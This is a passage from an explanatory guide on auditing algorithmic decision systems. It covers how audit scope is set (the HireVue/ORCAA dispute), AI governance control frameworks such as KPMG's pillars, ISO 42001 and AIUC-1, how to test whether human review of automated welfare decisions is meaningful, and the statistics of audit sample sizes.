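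The sample of twenty people, interviewed at one location on one afternoon, is too small to represent everyone the cameras film. Most people working there declined to take part. Five of the twenty gave answers that contradicted their own rankings, though Sewandono found that removing these five made little difference to the order. The frequent visitors, at most five people, ranked technical robustness and safety third, while the occasional visitors ranked it fifth. A few more residents in the sample might have changed the scope. Interviewees often needed an explanation of the word "accountability", which may be why they ranked it near the bottom.

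The ranking also left out what is probably the most dangerous failure, an undercount of a dense crowd, which could lead crowd managers to act too late. Public Eye's developers report an accuracy of about 90%, well above the 70% they require, but none of the 76 questions requires an auditor to check this figure. The question about acceptable performance belongs to technical robustness, which the ranking excluded. Fairness was included, although Sewandono thought Public Eye's design left little risk of bias.

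Auditors should still ask the people affected, but people can rank only the harms they know about, and a household may not know that a score led to its visit. Sewandono recommends focus groups, in which an auditor can explain the topics and choose a more balanced set of participants. One of the interviewed auditors suggested adding an assessment of the biggest risks. With both, the visitors could have put privacy on the list and the auditor could have added the accuracy of the counts.

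### The dispute over HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on qualities such as communication and adaptability, based on their recorded answers to interview questions and how they play short games. After critics accused the software of bias, the company published an audit by the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers a single use case, ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. In that use case, the highest-scoring applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-scoring were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

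ORCAA stated plainly that its audit was not comprehensive and that it excluded custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict results such as sales at a particular employer. The use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one that would raise hard questions about fairness. That is a reasonable argument for a narrow scope, as long as nobody assumes the findings apply to the rest of HireVue's business.

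Within the use case, ORCAA started from the concerns of the people it interviewed, who included HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical applicants. This led it to discover that the share of videos HireVue set aside for a human to score, about 5% overall, differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority applicants more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. ORCAA does not report whether more of those applicants then got interviews. It also accepted HireVue's word on which remedies the company had put in place.

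In its announcement, HireVue (2021) called the assessment "a representative use case". It also quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but replaced "The" before "assessments" with its own name. This made a finding about one group of products seem to cover all of HireVue's assessments, although the announcement later identified the one ORCAA had examined. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could read the report and compare the two texts.

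Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in an article that Low (2021) reposted that the audit had skipped the products that had drawn the criticism, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. He was largely right. ORCAA did record worries about facial analysis, but HireVue was already phasing it out and planned to remove it from older models only as each came up for annual review.

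In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. She said the two had worked together to choose one that overlapped with the assessments most applicants take. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. In both accounts, ORCAA wanted a challenging or concrete case and HireVue helped choose it. The accounts conflict on whether the case was representative, and on that point the auditor's signed-off report is better evidence than its client's publicity.

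The more serious gap was within the use case. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not independently analyse the company's data or evaluate its models directly. Zuloaga said that the company had not restricted access and that ORCAA had concentrated on how the algorithm affected people. An audit can therefore start with the people affected without independently testing what happened to them. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI audit group ForHumanity, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that reports like ORCAA's were "a consulting gig" and not audits.

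Brookings contrasts the work with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring software company. The researchers in that audit examined data, source code and seven models, some of which they picked at random from recent clients. They also did not publish bias figures for the finished models. For a company with many models, Brookings recommends a random sample, perhaps with separate draws for different types of model or job. With random sampling, neither the client nor the auditor chooses which models are examined.

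In 2023, HireVue commissioned further audits for New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They covered several job levels and uses, and tested for bias by race, gender and combinations of the two. The law had widened the scope to more products but did not add disability, which had been among the concerns in 2020. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) describes routine outside audits as checks that the company's tools meet professional and regulatory standards. An audit with that purpose will tend to cover the harms named in those standards.

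### Signs that the scope left out the likely harm

A reader who has only the finished report can still look for gaps. A gap does not prove that anyone came to harm, and a careful auditor may disclose several.

- The conclusion is broader than the scope. It refers to "the system" or "the assessments", but the opening pages name one product, one version or one group of users.
- The account stops at the score. There are no figures for stopped payments, rejected applications, staff who overruled the system or successful appeals.
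- The complaints that led to the audit are missing from it. Press coverage from before the audit is often enough to check this, as Engler's comparison for HireVue showed.
- The dates do not fit. The auditor tested a version that came into use after the complaints, or closed the period before appeals could finish.
- Everyone the auditor consulted works for the organisation, buys from it or speaks on behalf of the people affected. If the auditor did ask those people directly, the report should say how many, where, and which tests changed as a result.
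- The records cover only those who stayed in the process. HireVue found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, but its data could not show who had given up before they began.

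## Choosing the criteria: what AI control frameworks contain

After agreeing the scope, the benefits agency and its auditor need criteria for judging what the auditor finds. They rarely have to write these criteria from scratch. The Dutch auditors whom Sewandono interviewed took their questions from published frameworks, and a client can also propose a framework that it already follows. Many of these are control frameworks, which list risks and the controls an organisation should have for each.

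Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If criteria are set in law, or issued by a recognised standards body after an open process, the auditor can normally presume they are suitable. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing likely to affect the intended users' decisions. Because completeness depends on the intended users, a framework can be complete for the agency's board and still omit what a household would most want to know.

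### KPMG's ten pillars

KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* is a guide for risk managers, compliance staff, lawyers and internal auditors. It groups AI risks under ten "pillars". Each pillar has a table that lists broad categories of risk and the specific risks within them, with a description of what could go wrong and a few suggested controls for each.

| Pillar | One of the suggested controls, in shortened form |
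|---|---|
| Accountability | Keep an up-to-date inventory of AI systems and their uses |
| Data integrity | Check training and test data for gaps and errors |
| Explainability | Record who reviews the system's outputs and when they can override it |
| Fairness | Compare regular fairness assessments with limits set in advance |
| Privacy | Record the reason and the approval for obtaining training data |
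| Reliability | Give staff, users and others a way to report errors and biases |
| Safety | Answer reports of wrong decisions and reverse them in good time |
| Security | Attack the system in a test to find its weaknesses |
| Sustainability | Monitor energy use and emissions |
| Transparency | Warn users that outputs may be inaccurate |

KPMG describes the list as illustrative and incomplete, and does not expect every organisation to adopt every control. The list covers only risks specific to AI, so an organisation still needs its ordinary controls over IT and data.

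### One fairness risk, from the statement to the evidence

One row under fairness has the title "Unfair results due to bias and inclusivity". The risk is that an organisation pays no attention to bias, or never works out which groups its system might treat differently, and ends up discriminating against some people or excluding them. KPMG suggests four controls:

1. Choose algorithms that fit the organisation's own guidance on fairness and risk.
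2. Assess fairness periodically, compare the results with tolerance levels set in advance, and fix problems as necessary.
3. Check, before and after launch, whether the system handles data about different sub-populations accurately.
4. Monitor outputs for bias after launch and correct any problems promptly.

An organisation has to turn these into instructions that someone can follow. The guide gives a few examples. In one, from the accountability pillar, the owner of an AI system reviews a sample of its outputs every quarter, and staff resolve any large variance within five business days. The only example for fairness is a yearly training course with a pass mark of 85%. An auditor could confirm that every developer passed the course without learning how the system had treated people.

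For the second control, the benefits agency might write: "Every January, the head of data analysis calculates the rate of visits that found nothing wrong for each age group. The head reports any group with more than one and a half times the overall rate to the director." KPMG's guide stops at the control and does not list evidence. An auditor would probably request:

- the policy that sets the limit, with a date and the approver's name, to show that the agency chose the limit before it saw the results;
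- the agency's reasons for comparing age groups;
- the data and code behind the latest calculation, so that the auditor can repeat it;
- the signed result, and minutes or an email showing that the director received it;
- for any group over the limit, a record of what staff changed and whether the change worked.

Some framework publishers also write instructions for auditors. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, includes a control on independent assessments. It directs auditors to examine the organisation's written procedures for these assessments and to verify that the organisation keeps a list of the standards that apply to it. Auditors who follow instructions like these collect many documents about how an organisation works but few about what happened to people.

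Suppose the agency can supply everything on the auditor's list. People under 40 head 4,000 of its 10,000 households, and those households had 300 of the year's 700 fruitless visits, or 75 per 1,000 households. The other 6,000 households had 400 visits, or 67 per 1,000. Both rates are far below the limit of 105, so the agency has followed its control and found no problem. But when the same visits are sorted by district, the rate in the ten affected districts is 168 per 1,000, which is 2.4 times the overall rate. If the agency had compared districts but set its limit at 2.5 times the overall rate, it would also have found no problem. The guide lets the organisation choose both the groups and the limit.

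An auditor who had good evidence for all four controls might still not know:

- whether any claimants, or an organisation that represents them, had a say in which groups the agency compares;
- how many households lost payments after a visit, and for how long, because the controls deal with the system's outputs and a stopped payment is a decision that staff make afterwards;
- whether the households knew that a model had selected them, and whether they could challenge the selection;
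- whether the agency repaid people it had wronged, as well as correcting the model;
- whether the overall rate was acceptable, since a system that sends pointless visits to every group equally often would pass a comparison between groups.

Other parts of the guide fill some of these gaps. Another row under fairness recommends consulting diverse stakeholders during development, and the reliability and safety pillars include the complaint channels and reversals in the table above. But an agency that orders an audit of "fairness" may well limit it to the fairness pillar. The guide also describes harm mostly from the organisation's perspective. It warns that biased AI can perpetuate inequality, but the losses it then names are public trust and "legal, reputational, or financial loss".

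### AI in Control and the city of Amsterdam

KPMG had been selling a framework for several years before it published this guide. In February 2019 it launched AI in Control, a set of methods, tools and recommended controls built around integrity, explainability, fairness and agility (KPMG, 2019). The announcement, which predates ORCAA's audit of HireVue, quotes ORCAA's head, Cathy O'Neil, welcoming a collaboration that would let her firm review more algorithms.

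Four months later, Sokalski, Klous and Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Controlling AI*, set out the firm's thinking in more detail and replaced agility with resilience. They advised business leaders to find out who had trained a model, where its data came from and what had changed since. They also warned that a model can use a postal code as a proxy for ethnicity or income, even if nobody recorded those characteristics. Such a proxy might explain the pattern in the agency's ten districts. The four controls in KPMG's later fairness row do not mention proxies, although an auditor could look for them while carrying out the third.

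By 2023 the framework had become a long list of risks and controls. KPMG's *AI in Control* (2023), a leaflet from the Swiss firm, counts 75 risks and 106 controls in 17 categories and maps them to COBIT, a widely used framework for governing IT. Elsewhere it gives the totals as 78 and 108. This minor difference suggests that the list was still changing, so a reader of an audit report would need to know which version the auditor had used. In the leaflet, KPMG also offers both to assess a client's AI governance and to design and implement it, which would create a self-review threat if one client bought both services.

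Amsterdam was the showcase for the 2019 launch. The announcement names one algorithm, which sorted residents' reports about problems in public spaces, such as rubbish in the street. The software identified the type of problem and routed each report to a municipal unit. The city also planned to use it to assess how urgent each report was.

KPMG saw a risk in the location data, because the algorithm might learn a pattern tied to a place and apply it as a rule. For example, if street crews had always been slow to respond in one neighbourhood, a model trained on their records might treat complaints from there as less urgent. An auditor could check for this by comparing how long similar complaints waited in different neighbourhoods.

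The announcement was made during the work and contains no results. KPMG later reported on its website that it had helped identify risks in the design and delivery of algorithms and developed a governance framework, working with partners from universities, business and the community. That account does not name any algorithms or describe any tests or findings. The two accounts do not show whether KPMG compared neighbourhoods, how many other algorithms it examined or whether the city changed anything as a result.

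Neither of KPMG's two accounts mentions an assurance conclusion, and developing a client's governance framework is advisory work. Amsterdam may have found it useful, but the accounts provide almost no evidence about whether AI in Control can detect harm to residents.

### Five other sets of criteria

An auditor who does not want to use a firm's own framework has several public alternatives. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. IDW PS 861, from the German institute of public auditors, covers voluntary audits of AI systems outside the audit of accounts. It builds on the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, so the audit ends in an assurance conclusion. NOREA, the professional body for Dutch IT auditors, has published guiding principles for investigating AI.

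In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The newest of the five frameworks, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), dates from October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 (an accountants' report on a service provider's controls) with AIUC's own standard for AI agents.

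| Criteria | Management | Technical behaviour | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The main subject, from policies and roles to internal audits | Requires processes for testing and monitoring, but no particular level of performance | Requires an assessment of effects on individuals, groups and society, but sets no limit on harm |
| IDW PS 861 | Governance and monitoring of the AI system | Performance, traceability and IT security | Ethical and legal requirements, which can include non-discrimination |
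| NOREA principles | Responsibilities and oversight during the system's life | Data, model and operation | Include fairness, but the auditor has to turn the principles into tests |
| NIST framework | Policies, roles and the handling of risks | Validity, reliability, safety and security, among others | Bias, harm to communities and ways to appeal, with tolerance left to the organisation |
| AICPA and AIUC | The provider's general controls, through SOC 2 | Tests of how agents handle errors, attacks and private data | Societal risk is one of six areas, but the announced purpose is to review business risk |

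The NIST framework addresses affected people most explicitly. It separates harm to people from harm to organisations, and recommends that communities be able to report problems and appeal against a system's results. The agency could follow this advice and still decide for itself how many pointless visits to tolerate. NIST offers no certificate, so an audit against its framework uses whatever specific criteria the auditor and client draw from it.

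IDW PS 861 is closest to the assurance engagements the agency considered earlier. An auditor can conclude either that the client's measures were suitable on a given date or that they also worked throughout a period. The second conclusion is much more useful to a household, provided the measures address something that happens to households.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

ISO 42001 requires written policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An annex lists 38 controls, and the agency would record which ones it applies and why it leaves out the others. It would also have to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society.

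But the standard leaves the agency to decide what to do about the effects it finds. Suppose the agency's assessment records that pointless visits cluster in ten districts. The managers decide that the savings justify the visits, write down their reasons and promise to review the decision next year. A certifier could find that the agency had followed its process. If a law forbade the pattern, the certifier might object that the agency had not considered its legal duties, but the certificate would not settle whether the model was lawful.

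Because of this limit, the international rules for certifiers prohibit a client from putting a management system mark on a product, or using it in any other way that suggests the product conforms. The certificate also names the part of the organisation it covers, which may be a single department. A software company can still truthfully advertise an ISO 42001 certificate next to a hiring tool that nobody outside the company has tested for bias, and a customer may not realise that the certificate applies to the management system, not the tool.

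Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, says the first covers high-level governance and the second covers the agents themselves. Both certifications are recent. Sensiba says ANAB, an American body that approves certifiers, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024.

### What the AIUC-1 tests are for

AIUC-1 examines a product's behavior more directly. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, divided among data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. The accounting firm Schellman assessed Fieldguide, a company that makes AI software for auditors, when it earned the certificate. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, and testers retest the agents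 at least once a quarter. A yearly audit of a system that changes every month could miss many problems that quarterly tests would catch.

The tests mostly cover what matters to a company that wants to buy or use an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance says the standard is designed to "unlock enterprise adoption". In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners present their joint offering as the first comprehensive independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents. None of the standard's six areas has fairness in its title, though an auditor could test for bias under safety or societal risks.

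KPMG's own certificate, for example, covers an agent that interviews the firm's professionals and summarises their expertise for use in client work. KPMG says the tests included false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. These tests are sensible for that agent, but they would not reveal whether an agent used to rank job applicants ranked equally qualified men and women differently. Aisha Tahirkheli, who works on trusted AI at KPMG, told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risks.

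AIUC also accredits the auditors who apply its standard, which gives it a lot of control over how strictly they interpret the criteria. For ISO 42001, independent accreditation bodies approve the certifiers.

### How DNA software could meet a standard and miss its purpose

Even criteria with the right purpose can permit a weak audit if their wording is loose. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found this in a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA. A sample from a crime scene often mixes DNA from several people, and the software calculates how strongly it points to a particular suspect. The result is a likelihood ratio:

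likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed. A wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

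A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published its standard for these tests, ASB 018, in 2020. As Jin and colleagues read the standard, the tests should show which kinds of sample the software can analyse reliably, and the laboratory should not use it on others. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another, a judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the results.

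Jin and colleagues split the standard into individual requirements and checked five public reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs, against them. The reports came from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. All five could pass on a lenient reading of the requirements but fell short of the standard's purpose.

| Purpose of the standard | Loose wording | What the reports show |
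|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Tests must "include" an evaluation of the analyst's inputs | Palm Beach and Maryland measured errors using the true number of contributors |
| Judge performance against limits set in advance | Tests must "address" accuracy and related measures | Maryland found up to 16% false negatives and described the performance as expected |
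| Test enough samples | Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies | To see whether repeated runs agreed, Maryland used one mixture, while a New York report used eight samples |
| Restrict use where the software is unreliable | The standard does not define "limitations" | No laboratory used the failures it saw to rule out any type of sample |

The first row matters because analysts in real cases do not know the true number of contributors. In one of the New York reports, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples. An evaluation that supplies the right number therefore leaves out a common source of error. New York used its analysts' estimates, but it assumed, without testing, that a trained analyst would notice and correct a strange result. The benefits agency could make the same assumption about inspectors who work from a misleading score.

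A false positive occurs when the software links someone to a sample that does not contain their DNA. New York treated likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This protects suspects from weak results, but not from false results well above 1,000, which can occur when a suspect's DNA resembles that of a real contributor.

The study shows what the standard allows but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was ambiguous, and an official assessor might be stricter. The reports are the laboratories' own validation studies, though the software's developer seems to have carried out some of the work. Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the reports were older than the standard. The developer counts 91 American laboratories among its users, but the public repository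 held only these five reports. Two members of the research team regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them direct experience of the problem and perhaps a stake in the argument.

The findings are still a useful warning for people who write AI control frameworks. KPMG's fairness controls are stricter than the DNA standard, ASB 018, in one respect, because they call for tolerance levels set in advance. But phrases such as "as necessary" and "diverse sub-population data" leave as much room for interpretation as ASB 018 does. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do the work, the minimum they must do and which steps come first. They also want people other than a standard's users, such as defence lawyers, to help write it. For a welfare framework, that would mean claimants or their representatives.

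### The case for control frameworks

Control frameworks are still useful because without one, two auditors examining the benefits agency could choose entirely different questions. A shared list also lets next year's auditor repeat this year's work and lets the ministry compare the agency with others. But if the list has a gap, repeated audits can miss the same problem each time. Similarly, the five STRmix reports resembled each other partly because laboratories used a reporting template from the developer, so a weakness in the template could affect many laboratories at once.

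Controls also help auditors find the causes of pointless visits, which counting the visits does not reveal. KPMG's guide recommends recording where all training data came from. If such a record confirmed that the model had learned from inspectors who concentrated on the ten districts, the agency would need different training data, and moving the threshold for a visit would not be enough.

Controls can also work before anyone is harmed. When the agency retrains its model in January, it has no visit results for the new version, but an auditor can already check whether staff tested it and fixed any serious problems before using it. An outcome test would not be possible until inspectors had visited enough households to reveal a pattern, and households could be harmed in the meantime.

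The other advantage is clear responsibility. The agency's data team might think stopped payments are the payment office's responsibility, while the payment office blames the score. KPMG suggests a chart that assigns each action to a role, and a control normally names the person who must carry it out. The director then knows whom to ask if a claimant's complaint or an auditor's finding goes unanswered.

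A framework can keep these advantages and also cover outcomes. The agency could rewrite its fairness control to require the head of benefits to calculate each district's rate of pointless visits over the past year and count the households that lost payments, repeating this every three months. If the rate in any district exceeded 105 per 1,000, staff would stop suspending payments there until they had found the cause, and would repay anyone who had lost money after a visit that found nothing wrong. An auditor could test this control as easily as the one about age groups, and would be much less likely to miss a failure.

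## Testing whether the controls work

Once the benefits agency and its auditor have agreed on criteria, the auditor tests the agency's controls by asking three questions about each one. Is it designed well enough to catch the problem if staff follow it? Has the agency put it into practice, or only written it into a policy? Did it work throughout the audit period?

The method comes from financial auditing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its accounts, a control is well designed if it would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. To test its operation, the auditor checks whether staff carried it out that way and had the necessary authority and competence. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published for audits of federal agencies, adds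 a step between these two, in which the auditor determines whether the agency has put the control in place as designed.

The order matters because a badly designed control can run as designed all year and still prevent nothing, as with some of the flaws in Australia's automated welfare penalties.

### Kinds of evidence

Suppose the agency also has a model that checks new benefit applications, and last year it flagged 400 as probably ineligible. The agency refuses a flagged application unless a member of staff overrides the flag. The control is "a caseworker reviews every flagged application". An auditor could collect several kinds of evidence about this control.

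| Evidence | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Asks caseworkers how they review a flag | Staff may describe the procedure instead of their habits |
| Observation | Sits beside a caseworker for a morning | People take more care when an auditor is watching |
| Documents | Reads the procedure and the signed files | A signature proves only that someone signed |
| Repeating the control | Has someone review the same applications again and compares the decisions | Slow, and the reviewer must know benefits law |
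| Walk-through | Follows one application from the form to the refusal letter | One case may not be typical |
| Sample | Checks some of the 400 files | Can easily miss rare errors |
| Analysis of all records | Checks all 400 in the database | Covers only what the database records |

The first four rows follow the PCAOB's order, from weakest to strongest. As in any reasonable assurance engagement, interviews alone are not enough. A walk-through usually combines all four methods on a single case, with the auditor using the same documents and software as the staff. It is ordinarily enough to test a control's design, and may also be enough to test the operation of a low-risk control. Sampling and analysis of all records concern how many cases the auditor examines, so either can be used with a strong or weak test.

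### How the caseworker review passes

The auditor starts with the control's design. The written procedure requires a caseworker to review each flag before the agency sends a refusal, and caseworkers have the authority to override the model. As designed, this control would catch the model's mistakes.

The auditor does a walk-through to confirm that the control exists. During it, a caseworker opens an application, reads the payslips, telephones the applicant and signs off after 12 minutes.

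To test operation, the auditor picks 25 of the 400 files at random. Each has a sign-off from an authorised caseworker, dated before the refusal. The auditor then searches the database and finds 400 sign-offs for 400 flags. The control has passed all three tests.

The same database shows that, across 400 reviews, caseworkers overrode only two flags and spent an average of 20 seconds on each file. That is too little time to read an applicant's payslips, so they were probably accepting the model's answer without checking it. But an auditor who counted only missing signatures as exceptions would have none to report.

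Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found something similar in recruitment. Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates, but the evidence indicated that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, the manager had been trained to review every score, but read only the applications the software had marked green, looked at some of the amber ones and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. An auditor who sampled only successful candidates would have found real reviews and missed the cursory ones.

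In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority wrote to the tax administration to request a plan for testing its selection tools. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), a finance ministry memo, records the regulator's concern that the tax administration did not always have meaningful human review after automated selection, or could not show that it did. These are separate findings for an auditor, because a meaningful review can take place without being documented.

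Human review can also work. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers used an algorithm's risk scores. The scores helped workers reduce their tendency to investigate Black children, and the workers prevented some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm alone would have caused. An auditor therefore has no good reason to assume in advance that a human review is effective or ineffective.

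### How to expose an empty review

A stricter test of the design would already have raised doubts. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, lists questions for organisations that design such reviews. They cover whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data, and on what basis they should go against it. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

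One of the draft's examples is an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. An algorithm can misinterpret the blank. If the agency's caseworkers see only the score and the data behind it, even a diligent caseworker could make the same mistake. The control would then fail on design, which the auditor could establish without examining any case files.

The auditor can also look at the review times and the override rate, though neither is conclusive. A review time might be short because the caseworker read the file the day before and opened it again only to sign. Two overrides in 400, or 0.5%, would be right if the model had made only two mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges departed from a risk tool's recommendations in 30% of cases. That makes 0.5% look suspicious, but it doesn't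 make 30% the right target. The review also cites a 2024 study of sentencing in which race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, so frequent overrides can introduce a bias of their own.

Repeating the review on cases where the caseworker agreed with the model is the test most likely to show whether the review works. The auditor draws 40 of those 398 files at random and gives them to an experienced benefits assessor from outside the team, who sees the application and supporting documents but neither the score nor the caseworker's decision. The auditor hides the score because people tend to follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and auditors are probably susceptible too.

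Suppose the assessor would have approved six of the 40. A second assessor should check those six, since competent people can disagree about a borderline claim. If the second assessor agrees, 15% of the sampled refusals were wrong. The same rate across all 398 would mean about 60 people. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 30%, but even 6% would mean more than 20 people were wrongly refused benefits, which would outweigh any number of signatures.

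The auditor can also plant errors. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) quotes the Dutch draft's suggestion of "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds reviewers misleading data or outputs to see if they notice. The auditor could add 20 invented applications with obvious faults, such as an income ten times too high because of a misplaced comma. Caseworkers who read the files would catch most of these faults. The test needs management's consent and careful handling, because staff may resent it and an invented case must never affect a real person's payments.

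The agency could also make the control easier to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's, and give reasons whether or not they agree with it. It also recommends keeping workloads manageable, because large volumes lead reviewers to rubber-stamp. At 15 minutes a file, 400 proper reviews would take 100 hours, so an agency that allows its caseworkers two hours has in effect chosen not to have the control.

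### What 25 clean files prove

After choosing the right test, the auditor still has to decide how many files to check. Suppose the agency makes 50,000 payment decisions a year. The auditor picks 25 at random, examines each one properly and finds no errors.

If a share *p* of all the decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 are right is (1 − *p*)^25. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

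(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11

After finding no errors in 25 files, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 11%, which in this case still allows for more than 5,000 wrong decisions.

Now suppose that 100 of the 50,000 decisions (0.2%) are wrong. The chance that 25 files include at least one of them is 1 − 0.998^25, or about 5%. The auditor would need about 1,500 files for a 95% chance of finding one.

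| Files checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of catching an error if 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2% |
| 25 | 11% | 5% |
| 45 | 6% | 9% |
| 60 | 5% | 11% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 95% |

Auditors usually work near the top of this table. In 2023, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined the methods of seven large firms for its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. For a control that operates many times a day, the firms tested between 10 and 60 items if they expected no failures. Two firms let their auditors plan for one failure, which raised the sample from 25 to 40. For a control that operates quarterly, such as a regular bias test, the minimum was between one and three items. Some firms initially struggled to explain how they had derived their methods from statistical models, often because they had done so decades earlier.

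The GAO's manual for federal audits allows auditors to test a sample of 45 items for controls that operate more than once a week. If they find no failures, they can be 90% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. When an agency's controls are weak, auditors testing whether it followed a legal rule must sample at least 58 items, at 95% confidence. If an auditor cannot examine a selected file, for example because the agency lost it, the file generally counts as a failure. An auditor who finds too many failures cannot simply add more files and read the result from the table used for the original sample.

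These sizes make sense in financial audits. A company's accounts can contain many small errors and still be materially correct, and the GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors also test the figures. An audit that covers only AI controls may include no other tests. A 5% failure rate would also mean the control failed on 2,500 of the agency's 50,000 decisions. Each failure could affect someone's rent, and overpaying one household doesn't make up for underpaying another.

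Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade commentary, criticises AI governance programmes that begin by choosing to audit 5%, 10% or 20% of decisions, because a percentage means little without considering the kind of decision being audited. The arithmetic supports this, since in a large population the number of files audited matters far more than the percentage, and the right number depends on how rare and how serious the error is.

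### Errors the auditor does not recognise

All of these calculations assume that auditors will recognize an error when they see it. In the case of the blank address field, an auditor who does not know about protected addresses will see an incomplete application refused for being incomplete, and will record no exception.

If the auditor recognises only one in four wrong decisions, the 0.2% error rate looks like 0.05%. The chance of finding a problem in 1,500 files falls from 95% to about 53%. If the auditor cannot recognise the error at all, checking all 50,000 files will not find it.

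The auditor needs someone who knows benefits law and claimants' lives, such as an experienced assessor or a welfare adviser, because larger samples and better statisticians don't solve this problem. But even an expert can't spot some errors, such as the clustering of visits in ten districts, from a single file.

### Testing everything, or testing the likeliest cases

One way to avoid the risk of an unlucky sample is to examine every record. KPMG's *The Future of Internal Audit with AI* (2026) recommends that internal auditors use AI to analyse full sets of records for unusual patterns, then investigate the exceptions. In the agency's case, an auditor could compare the timestamps of every flag, sign-off and refusal in an afternoon if the records were in good order.

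The work then moves to preparing data and following up exceptions. Some of the firms told the FRC that clients' data were too poor for this kind of analysis, and that they had trouble recruiting people with the right skills. If the software marks 1% of the 50,000 decisions as unusual, someone has to read 500 files. The analysis also depends on what the agency recorded. The auditor in the example had already tested all 400 sign-offs, and the control passed.

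Targeted samples take less work. Under the GAO's manual, auditors can select items they have reason to think are wrong. At the agency, these might be refusals that took less than 30 seconds, applications with blank fields, decisions later reversed on appeal, or cases from the ten districts. Auditors could easily learn more from 20 such files than from 200 random ones.

But the results apply only to the selected files. If 12 of the 20 are wrong, the auditor cannot conclude that 60% of all decisions are wrong, or even that the problem is common. The auditor also has to know where to look, so targeting works best for harms that somebody has already complained about. The GAO lets auditors target one part of the population and randomly sample the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so a company can't predict them.

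### When the system changes after the audit

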